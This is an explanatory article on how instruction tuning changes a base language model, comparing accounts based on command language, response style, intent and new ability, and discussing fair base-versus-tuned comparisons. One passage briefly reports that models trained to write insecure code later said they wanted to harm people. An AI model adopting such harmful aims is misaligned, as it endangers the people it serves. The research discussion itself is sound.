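# What Instruction Tuning Changes in a Language Model: Command Language, Response Style, Intent and Purpose

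## What a base model does with a request, and what instruction tuning trains

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. It follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, and trains the model further on requests paired with the responses that developers want. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and one that has also been through instruction tuning is called a tuned model. Given a question, a base model continues the text, while a tuned model answers it. Researchers disagree about what the model learns during instruction tuning.

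### Next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these predictions yields the probability of a whole text, as Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, writes it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

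Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It is about 0.69 when p is 1/2 and about 4.6 when p is 1/100. To produce text, a program picks a token from the predictions, appends it and runs the model again.

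This procedure treats a request like any other text. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". The text could continue with a recipe or with another request, such as "Give me a recipe for cake". Another request is plausible because a line like the first could easily appear in a list of similar lines, whereas a page with a real recipe tends to open with the name of the dish. Both continuations are reasonable guesses about the document, but only the recipe would help someone who wants to make tiramisu.

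*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) shows how the base model GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 returned more requests of the same form, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

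A base model can also give the right answer and then keep going. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, and eventually the day of the week on which 2009 began. Given the same opening, Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

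So the knowledge was there before any tuning, and some of the tendency to answer can come from the prompt alone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each request to get GPT-3 to follow instructions, without changing its parameters. Human raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the added examples 71% of the time.

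### The pairs, the loss and the chat template

Instruction tuning starts from a set of instruction-response pairs written by people or by another language model. These sets vary widely in size. LIMA, a hand-picked collection that Hewitt and colleagues use, has 1,030 pairs. InstructGPT's first stage had about 13,000 prompts, and Tülu 3's had about a million, most of them synthetic.

Training then proceeds much as before. The model receives a request and the first part of its response, predicts the next token of the response, and incurs the penalty −log p for the token that the pair actually contains. Summing over the tokens gives −log p(response | request), and the quantity that training minimises is the mean over all k pairs:

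loss = (1/k) · Σᵢ −log p(responseᵢ | requestᵢ)

This is the pretraining loss, except that it usually leaves out the tokens of the request, which practitioners call masking. Lambert's explanation is that developers want a model that produces good responses and don't need one that predicts what users will type. The model still receives the request as context, and its errors on the response also change how it processes the request. The model can therefore still learn to read commands, even though masking removes any reward for producing them.

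The choice is a convention, and some researchers have departed from it. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on the tokens of both request and response. At best, this more than doubled the score on one test of open-ended answers. The gains came mainly with long requests and short responses, or with few training examples. The researchers attributed them to less overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. They do not propose their method as a general replacement. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the choice as a matter of degree and covers 525 models trained with different weights on request and response tokens.

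The input also has to show the model where the request ends. The software does this with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers wrapped around every message. One marker opens the user's turn, another opens the assistant's turn, and a special token closes the response. Many templates add a system message at the top, with instructions from whoever runs the service. The software writes out the conversation through the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the closing token. A tuned model is thus still a next-token predictor, continuing a document in which an assistant is about to speak.

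Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions held when they replaced the words "user" and "assistant" inside the markers with the letters A and B. They tested this because the original words already suggest a conversation, which might have contributed to the results.

Lambert suggests a small experiment to watch the change happen, which trains OLMo 2 1B, a base model with one billion parameters, on the human-written pairs in No Robots and prints its answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. At first the output wanders, echoes the prompt and contains garbled versions of the template's markers. A few hundred steps later, the model gives short answers to those prompts and stops where it should. Instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments than pretraining does. For the OLMo 2 models, its peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was thirty times smaller.

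### From task collections to InstructGPT

Instruction tuning grew out of work on standard language-processing tasks. In 2021 and 2022, several groups took existing datasets for tasks such as translation, classification and question answering, rewrote each task as a plain-language instruction, and each trained a single model on the whole collection. FLAN and T0 are the best-known results. Surprisingly, the instruction format carried over to tasks the models had not been trained on, and their performance on those tasks improved.

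Ouyang and colleagues instead used prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, along with prompts written by a team of about 40 contractors, who also wrote the responses they considered desirable. For comparison, they trained one GPT-3 model on roughly a million examples from FLAN and another on roughly a million from T0. On customers' prompts, both performed slightly worse than the model trained on the 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues point to the mix of tasks, since classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. That is plausible, but the two kinds of data also differ in the style of the responses and in how carefully contractors considered what the customer wanted, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

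### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The demonstrations were only the first of InstructGPT's three steps, and the later two are a different sort of training. In the second step contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a request x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair of responses, its loss is

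−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the response that the contractor preferred, y₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. In the third step the tuned model wrote its own responses, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward, adjusted the model to score well with the reward model. A penalty for drifting away from the tuned model kept it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

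Training on such comparisons is called preference training. It can use reinforcement learning, but a popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning can also be used without preferences. In mathematics and programming, for example, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers use the result as the reward.

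Instruction tuning trains the model to imitate a given response token by token, while preference training compares whole responses and so also teaches the model what to avoid. In Ouyang and colleagues' ratings, the full InstructGPT model beat the version trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time. According to Lambert, the preference stage of the Tülu 3 recipe substantially raises the model's chattiness.

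Most chat models on release have gone through all of this. Comparing such a model with its base model measures the combined effect, so a friendly tone or frequent bullet points may owe little to instruction tuning. The Bush example has this weakness because Tülu 3 405B had also received preference training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI said the whole process for InstructGPT "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, a view close to what researchers later named the superficial alignment hypothesis.

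### Four tools for comparing models

Reading a model's answers shows only what it produces first. To assess other responses, a researcher can give the model a request together with a ready-made response and multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens (in practice, add their logarithms). The resulting probability may be tiny for every sensible answer and still be informative. A base model that would never write out a tiramisu recipe on request can still give that recipe a higher probability than an unrelated reply to the same request. Such comparisons need to account for length, since nearly every additional token lowers the probability.

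The usual measure of answer quality is the win rate. Two models answer the same requests, a judge picks the better answer to each, and a model's win rate is the share of requests on which its answer is picked, so 50% means the two are equal. The judge is often a language model. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this type, has a length-controlled version that corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Hewitt and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions of the same models and found that typical base-model output wins a low single-digit percentage of comparisons, while models with reasonable responses win more than 10%. The win rate records preferences and doesn't show whether a judge favoured an answer for its content or its polish. Human judges are also imperfect, and the contractors who rated InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

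Researchers use the other two tools to look inside the model. For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence is a command. The researcher fits the weights on labelled examples and tests them on new ones. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

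Steering can test whether a direction in the space of activations affects a model's behaviour or only correlates with it. The researcher picks a direction, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing. If adding a direction for commands makes the model treat a plain statement as something to carry out, that direction affects behaviour. Too large a multiple usually ruins the text, so a steering result needs comparison with random directions of the same size.

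### What the training pairs leave open

Suppose the request for tiramisu is paired with a good recipe as a training example. The request is a command. The recipe is written like an assistant's reply, in that it gets to the point, gives the steps in order and ends. It also gives the person what they wanted, and it reads as if written by someone whose job is to help. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately included several of these features. They told their contractors to infer the intent of whoever wrote the prompt, even when it contained no command, such as a prompt that only began a story about a frog, and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear.

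A model trained on thousands of requests paired with responses will probably answer a request for a cake recipe. It could have learned how to read a command, how a reply should sound, what the person asking wants, or what the one replying is there to do. The pairs contain all four, so we can't tell which the model learned just from the fact that it answers.

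## Four accounts of the change and what each predicts

We can't tell from a pair like the tiramisu example whether the model learns command language, response style, or intent and purpose. A fourth possibility is that tuning gives the model an ability that the base model lacked. We can test these accounts against each other only where their predictions differ, so we need to state each one more precisely than is usual.

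### Command language

On the command-language account, the model learns that "you" refers to it and that an imperative calls for compliance. Base models often continue a command with another command, as GPT-3 did with the moon-landing prompt, because commands in ordinary documents tend to come in lists. Instruction data contains thousands of examples in which a command is followed directly by its fulfilment. A model that learned only this pattern would carry out requests instead of continuing them.

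Hewitt and colleagues come closest to stating the account, as half of "one intuition" about tuning: the model learns that the request is something to follow and not a pattern to continue. The other half is that it learns which responses are desirable. They state the intuition to test it and do not defend it. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) says that a model that follows instructions will "always assume the input is an instruction", but this describes behaviour, and the paper otherwise treats tuning as a matter of style formatting. No named researcher appears to defend command language as the main thing that tuning teaches. It is best taken as a hypothesis that the form of the training data suggests.

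Some evidence from inside models supports this account. *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023) found that tuned models recognise the instruction part of a prompt and keep their responses tied to it. Their attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, also capture more relations that involve instruction verbs. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites these findings as a sign of deep change. But the 2023 paper also found that tuning turns pretrained knowledge towards user-oriented tasks, which could equally support an account based on intent rather than grammar.

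One objection comes from a LessWrong user called Jozdien, who replied to rpglover64's question *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* (2023) that base GPT-3 can already follow instructions, but that this ability is "veiled behind the more general interface". If that is right, pretraining taught the model to read commands, and tuning can at most make compliance the default.

A tuned model might be responding to grammar, in which case it would follow imperatives but treat a plain statement much as the base model would. Or it might be responding to the chat template's marker for the user's turn, in which case it would treat anything the user types as an instruction, whatever its grammar. Only the grammatical version is a claim about command language, and it is the easier one to refute.

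### Response style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the style account its standard form and its name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with ...". The web contains forum answers, novels, price lists and computer code, and a base model can produce all of them. Tuning narrows the output to text that looks like a reply. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a small set of examples should be enough for this, and they tuned their model on 1,000.

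A formula makes the strongest version exact. For a request x and a response y,

p_tuned(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) · s(y)

where s(y) is a score for how much y resembles an assistant's reply, and ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. Suppose that after the request for tiramisu, a base model gives a probability of 1/100 to a request for cake, 1/1,000,000 to a good tiramisu recipe and 1/100,000,000 to a good explanation of gravity. (These numbers are invented.) If tuning multiplies everything that reads like a reply by a million, the three weights become 0.01, 1 and 0.01, and the recipe gets 98% of the total. The score s does not depend on the request at all. The base model already ranked the recipe above the explanation of gravity, and tuning only had to lift both of them.

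The hypothesis does not make clear what "format" covers. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that "format", "knowledge" and "capabilities" all lack precise definitions, and they propose instead to measure the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score. If format includes everything that separates a good reply from other text, it includes helpfulness, and no experiment could count against the hypothesis. A testable version has to limit format to register, meaning grammar, vocabulary, layout and length.

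### Intent and purpose

On the third account, tuning teaches the model to act on what the user wants, in the voice of a speaker whose job is to help. The theory behind this account is about pretraining and predates today's chatbots.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the fact that people write documents because of their beliefs and aims, which also constrain what they write next. A language model is given only the text, so it will predict better if it can work out from the opening what kind of author wrote it. Andreas's example is a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would believe.

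He describes the production of text as three random draws:

(B, D) ~ p_agent  
I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)  
U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

An agent comes with beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U. Training data contains only the utterances. Prediction therefore has to run the process backwards, and an ideal predictor would weigh every kind of agent by how well it fits the text so far:

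p(next | text) = Σ p(next | agent, text) · p(agent | text)

Andreas claims that real models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations influence what the model writes, as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

He illustrates both with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. Of the articles the network then produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the rest only with an author who believes both sets. A linear probe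 on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time.

The experiment shows that a model can infer an author from unlabelled text and then write as that author. The authors it imitates differ only in what they believe, and none of them is trying to help or to sell anything. For desires, Andreas turns to TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and described a wish to answer truthfully raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The professor's prompt contained no facts that would help with the questions, so a change of speaker is a natural explanation,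 although the two prompts also differ in style. Andreas stresses that such results are evidence only of narrow slices of an agent's state, not of a general model of people's goals.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can simulate many characters, and that training after pretraining elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their claim covers more than instruction tuning, because this training also includes reinforcement learning. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the idea to Andreas and several others.

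Sources differ on whether the character existed before tuning selected it. According to a summary by the forum user jan, nostalgebraist argues in *the void* (2025) that the character is badly underspecified because the early training data contained no helpful AI assistants. Anthropic, however, extracted a direction in activation space that tracks how Assistant-like a model's persona is, and found that it was very similar in base models and their tuned versions. In the base models, the direction was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Both may be right, since a model could have learned the role of helper well without learning anything about the AI that fills it.

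The account makes separate claims about the two agents in a chat, the user and the speaker. The model infers the user's intent from the message, and the speaker's purpose determines what the model does with that inference. Tuning could in principle improve the inference without changing the purpose, or change the purpose without improving the inference. A con artist, for example, reads people accurately but does not help them, while a well-meaning clerk may misread a request and help with the wrong thing.

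### New ability

On the ability account, tuning adds skill or knowledge. This is hard to state precisely because a base model gives some probability, however small, to every text, even the correct proof of a theorem far too hard for it. In that sense, tuning never makes an impossible output possible. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviours that a model can already reach more likely, and creation as enlarging the set it can reach. Any test of the account therefore needs a limit on effort. A base model arguably has an ability if it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, but not if it would need a billion. The paper also warns against classifying a training method as elicitation or creation by its name alone. Good enough demonstrations may transmit behaviour that the model would not have produced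 on its own, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only amplify behaviour that was already there.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue most clearly for this account because their models' reasoning kept improving long after their style stopped improving. But they also write that tuned models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively", and the dispute is about which of these happens. Ability can also fall. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in some models, training after pretraining reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer.

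### What each account predicts

In principle, four tests can distinguish the accounts. The first gives a tuned model statements instead of commands, such as "A recipe for tiramisu would be useful tonight". The second, response tuning, removes the requests from the training data. The third gives the base model an assistant's register and changes nothing else. The fourth uses a linear probe to look for the user's intent in the base model's activations. In the table, "gain" means the improvement from base to tuned model. Intent and purpose have separate rows because their predictions differ.

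| Account | Commands become statements | Training without requests | Only the style changes | Probe of the base model for intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command language | Most of the gain disappears | Little or no gain | Little gain | No firm prediction |
| Response style | The gain stays | Most of the gain stays | Most of the gain appears | The probe succeeds |
| User's intent | The gain stays while the wish is clear | Some gain, if the base model can already infer the wish | Little gain | The probe succeeds, but intent has little effect on output before tuning |
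| Speaker's purpose | The gain stays | Most of the gain stays, because the responses show a helpful speaker | Little gain, unless the style implies a helper | No firm prediction; a probe for a helpful speaker should succeed |
| New ability | The gain stays | The gain on hard tasks shrinks | Replies look better and are right no more often | The probe fails, if reading intent is one of the new abilities |

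The statement test isolates the command-language account, since every other account predicts that the gain survives. It works only if the statement makes the user's wish as plain as the command did; otherwise, a drop could also reflect a failure to read intent. Response tuning could also count against the command-language account, but a good result would fit both the style and purpose accounts. Probing is less decisive. If the base model already represents what the user wants, that would count against the idea that tuning creates the representation, but it would not rule out anything else. Separating style from intent takes a further step, such as steering the model along the direction the probe found and checking whether its replies change.

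### Register as evidence of purpose

The style and purpose accounts are the hardest pair to separate. For any training example with input x and output y, Marks and colleagues ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that character. Helpers tend to set out steps patiently and in order. So a model trained on an assistant's style might infer an assistant's purpose from it, and a model steered towards helping might adopt the style because helpers write that way. Either result would fit both accounts.

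The confusion between style and purpose goes back to the data behind the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wanted responses in the style of a helpful AI assistant. They took answers from Stack Exchange automatically but picked Reddit posts by hand, because Reddit users tend to reward wit and sarcasm over information. Witty and informative answers differ in what their writers were trying to do as much as in how they wrote. Removing the quality and style filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered their model's helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, but this comparison also doesn't show which property of the answers mattered.

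A test therefore has to vary register while holding purpose fixed, or vary purpose while holding register fixed. One set of responses could fully help the user but read like a quick note from a friend. Another could have the headings, politeness and numbered steps of an assistant's reply but try throughout to sell the user something. If the sales pitches bring a base model closer to a tuned one than the notes do, register matters more than purpose on that measure.

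Marks and colleagues describe a result that shows the separation is possible. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary coding requests later said in unrelated conversations that they wanted to harm people. This broader change disappeared when researchers kept essentially the same code but had the user explicitly ask for it to be insecure. The difference was in what the code implied about the speaker.

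Commands and intent also overlap, because a command is the clearest sign of what someone wants. They differ in a request to translate the sentence "Close the door" into French, which contains an imperative that nobody wants the model to obey. Style can even be mistaken for ability. Zhou and colleagues began many of their answers by acknowledging the question, and suspected that this consistent format helped the model reason step by step.

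### The recovered share

To compare interventions, we need a common scale. The recovered share is the part of the gap between base and tuned model that an intervention closes:

recovered share = (intervention − base) / (tuned − base)

Suppose a base model scores 10 on a test, its tuned version scores 50, and the base model with an intervention scores 40. The intervention has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap, so its recovered share is 75%. A share below zero means the intervention made the base model worse, and a share above 100% means it raised the score more than tuning did. The share is very unreliable when the gap is small. If the base and tuned models score 10 and 12, one point of noise in the intervention score shifts the share by 50 percentage points. The shares of different interventions do not have to add up to 100%.

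One account dominates another when its intervention has the larger recovered share under a stated measure, so which account dominates can depend on the measure. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked math problems, then tested both on grade-school math problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the other got 46.5%, but a language model used to judge the answers chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time.

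## Choosing a base model and a fair comparison

The recovered share depends on which two models a researcher compares, and a poor choice of either can decide the result before the experiment starts. The choice of base model is the greater risk. If its pretraining text already contained many requests followed by answers, a little tuning will be enough to make it answer. A researcher could then conclude that tuning only selects a style, when the model had learned to handle requests from the same kind of data during pretraining. Probes have the same problem, because a base model might represent the user's intent only because it was pretrained on such data.

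### Instruction data in pretraining

Many developers now add such data on purpose, usually in mid-training, a shorter stage after the main run that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on the OLMo 2 models, reports that their mid-training mix raised scores on many benchmarks. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens from the FLAN task collection in that mix, or about 57 million documents. Lambert's experiment for watching instruction tuning happen uses a small OLMo 2 model, so the model had probably already been trained on instructions before the first step.

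The successor's base model also trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and 50 or 100 billion that prepare the model for long documents. The team included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later tuning. FLAN makes up 5.0% of that mix and Tülu 3's instruction-tuning set 1.1%. "Olmo 3 Base" is the model after all three stages, so it has in effect already had a light round of instruction tuning on Tülu 3's pairs.

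Developers also train their models on mixes that other developers have published. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training Instella-MoE on Olmo 3's mix, with changes only to some of the science and reasoning data.

Some developers have included instruction data in pretraining since at least late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, name Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo as examples. StableLM 2's developers reworked some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering.

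### Checkpoints from before the mixing

When developers publish checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, researchers can use one from before instruction data was mixed in. For Olmo 3, this is the last checkpoint of the first training stage. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used it for most of their experiments, along with the corresponding checkpoint of SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters. By their count, SmolLM3's first stage covered 8 trillion tokens and its later stages another 3.2 trillion. Those amounts don't show whether the later text contained instruction data, but a researcher who uses the first-stage checkpoint doesn't need to know.

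Hewitt and colleagues chose an older model instead, OLMo-7B-Feb2024. They relied on a public exchange on the project's website as evidence that its developers had not intentionally included instruction data. They ran the same experiments on Llama-2-7B, a stronger model for which they had no such assurance, and reached similar conclusions. This makes it less likely that earlier exposure to instruction data explains their results.

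The word "intentionally" matters because any model trained on the web has been trained on some requests followed by answers. Crawled web text contains FAQ pages, homework help and, since late 2022, conversations copied from chatbots. Using an early checkpoint rules out only the deliberate addition of such text in concentrated form.

An early checkpoint is also a weaker model, because mid-training improves mathematics, code and reasoning too, so results from it may not carry over to the models people use. One could run the same intervention on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after mid-training. A large difference would show that the result depends on that stage, but not which of its ingredients is responsible.

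### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show how much such exposure can distort a comparison. They call it "training on the test task", which means practising the kind of problem that a test contains without having seen the test itself. They collected 56 models that a public leaderboard classed as pretrained and whose technical reports mentioned no finetuning. Then they fitted this equation to the models' scores:

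A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C the computation used for pretraining, c the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

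The researchers then finetuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained much more from the finetuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers finetuned only a copy of each older model, the copies outscored the originals by about 9 and 22 points, much as the newer models had. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each answer by its probability, but they did when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one. The questions were the same, so memorised test items are an unlikely cause, and the newer models were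 probably just better at multiple choice.

Similarly, a small gain from instruction tuning on a recent base model may only mean that the model had already been trained on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task training before comparing them. That works for ranking models, but a study of instruction tuning has to measure the base model before any such training, so it needs a model that hasn't had any.

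### Refusals and conversations

When a model's training data is unpublished, its behaviour is often the only evidence of what it was trained on. Some base models refuse harmful requests, which looks like a trace of safety training. Sceptics doubt that Qwen's base models in particular are "pure". They have grounds for this, because according to Qwen2's technical report, the developers mixed instruction data into pretraining and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. Others correctly reply that the models still learned only by predicting the next token, but instruction tuning works the same way, so the dispute depends on what text the models saw.

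Refusal alone is weak evidence that a base model's training data contained chatbot output. In one informal test, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt labelled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of the refusals made little sense. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT, and the tester found no refusals of this kind in it. A model could learn to refuse from text in which people in service jobs turn down requests. The wording of a reply is better evidence, since a base model that begins with "As an AI language model" was almost certainly trained on chatbot output.

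Fluent conversation is similarly ambiguous. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, Thomas (2025) gave models a prompt presented as a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helpful, very intelligent bot, in which the user asked for a synonym for "bright". All four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, failed. The smallest only repeated the speakers' names, and the largest produced question marks. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which is smaller than the two largest GPT-2 models, replied that brightness is a synonym for illumination. When the user next asked for the opposite of "complicated", it answered "simple", then invented another question from the user and began to answer it.

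Thomas suggests that Qwen3's much larger and probably better training data made the difference, and notes that its model card doesn't mention instruction training. But Qwen's developers had put instruction data into the pretraining of earlier generations, so the omission is weak evidence that Qwen3 had none. Thomas also tested each model on a single conversation. He had once thought that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that handled such transcripts well, was a base model, and later concluded that it had had some instruction tuning.

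### Checking a candidate

The first step is to read the technical report as well as the model card, and to look up the data used in every training stage before the checkpoint. Phrases such as "instruction data", "synthetic question-answer pairs" and "annealing mix" (another name for the late, selective mix) are reasons to look more closely at the data.

If the data are public, the next step is to search them for the markers of common chat templates and for phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to help". A few hits are normal in web text, so it helps to count them separately for each training stage and to read some of the documents. *OLMoTrace* (2025) instead starts with a response from an OLMo model, highlights passages that also occur in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents from all stages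 of training. If an assistant's stock phrases appear in mid-training documents, the model was trained on them before instruction tuning.

The last step is to prompt the base model in three ways, with the same requests each time. The first is the bare request as plain text. A base model that regularly answers it and then stops has probably been trained on instruction data, since ordinary documents would give it little reason to stop there. The second puts the request in a transcript, as Thomas did, to test whether the model can play the part of someone who answers. The third puts a few requests with good answers before the new request.

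A model with clean pretraining can still succeed with the second or third prompt, because the prompt is itself an intervention that helps the model. URIAL, a fixed prompt with a few sample exchanges, gets base models to follow instructions this way. The score for plain requests should therefore be the baseline, with the other two scores reported beside it.

### The chat template as a handicap

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on identical chat-formatted prompts may be unfair, because the base model may never have seen the chat template's special tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompts used the chat format. This doesn't show that the model was pretrained without instruction data, because developers can add such data without using the template they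 later choose for chat.

Counting the gibberish as the base model's performance exaggerates the effect of tuning. Suppose a base model scores 0 with the template and 20 with a transcript, and its tuned version scores 50. Measured with the template, tuning adds 50 points, but 20 of those may come only from learning to read the markers. An intervention that taught only the markers would then have a recovered share of 40%.

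Using different prompt formats for the two models also confounds the comparison. To find out why a chat model uses so much philosophical vocabulary, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the base and tuned models open questions about what fascinates them. They used the chat format for the tuned model and a plain "Answer the following question" for the base model. The word "philosophy" appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers and in 34% of the tuned model's. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of training with that of the format, and suggest a cleaner test, which they did not run, of giving the base model a few examples in a matching format. Format effects can be large; Ettinger and colleagues point to a case in reinforcement learning where fixing the prompt template improved results more than the training did.

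### The tuned model

The tuned model should differ from the base model only in having had supervised instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained their own tuned model, using the same base model and markers as for their other interventions. To keep the comparison fair, they tried between 5 and 20 passes through the training data for every method and chose the number that worked best on a separate set of requests. They then averaged the results of five training runs for each method.

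An off-the-shelf chat model rarely meets this standard. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the first-stage checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B with the final Instruct version, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. This comparison suits their question about post-training as a whole. They note that the post-training data covered two of their tests, which could explain part of the improvement, and they added two other tasks as a check.

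The later stages can even change the property under study. For example, Ettinger and colleagues designed the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct to encourage concise responses.

Olmo 3's developers also release the checkpoint from directly after supervised tuning, which avoids this problem. But comparing it with the first-stage checkpoint attributes to tuning everything the model learned in mid-training and long-document training, including better mathematics. Tuning the first-stage checkpoint oneself gives a cleaner comparison. This takes little compute with a dataset the size of LIMA, and every other intervention can start from the same checkpoint.

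## Testing whether tuning teaches command language

If tuning teaches command language, its benefit should shrink when users stop giving commands, and a model tuned on data without commands should not follow them. Researchers have tested this by varying the prompts and the training inputs. A few have also garbled or reversed the instructions to see whether models use them at all.

### One request in four forms

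*Choice Over Control* (Dang, Goller and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people write with GPT-3, distinguishes a prompt that belongs to the text, such as "Once upon a time, I saw a fox ...", from an instruction about the text, such as "Write about the adventures of the fox." The model receives both as plain text, so without a chat template it can tell them apart only by their wording, and tuning could plausibly teach it the grammar that separates them.

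A test of this puts one request in several forms:

| Form | Prompt | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Write a recipe for tiramisu. | (reference) |
| Question | Could you write a recipe for tiramisu? | Addresses "you"; "yes" would be a literal answer |
| Statement | I would like a recipe for tiramisu. | Introduces a person with a wish |
| Bare title | Recipe for tiramisu | Looks like the top of a recipe page |

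The title is the awkward case, because a base model may well continue it with a recipe. Even if a tuned model did equally well on all four forms, its lead over the base model would then be smallest on the title, for a reason unrelated to learning commands. A tuned model's scores alone are therefore not enough. The quantity to look at is a difference between two gains:

difference = (tuned − base, with commands) − (tuned − base, with statements)

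Suppose the score rises from 5 to 50 with commands and from 8 to 48 with statements. The gains are 45 and 40, a difference of 5. If tuning worked by teaching command language, statements should gain little, and the difference should be close to 45.

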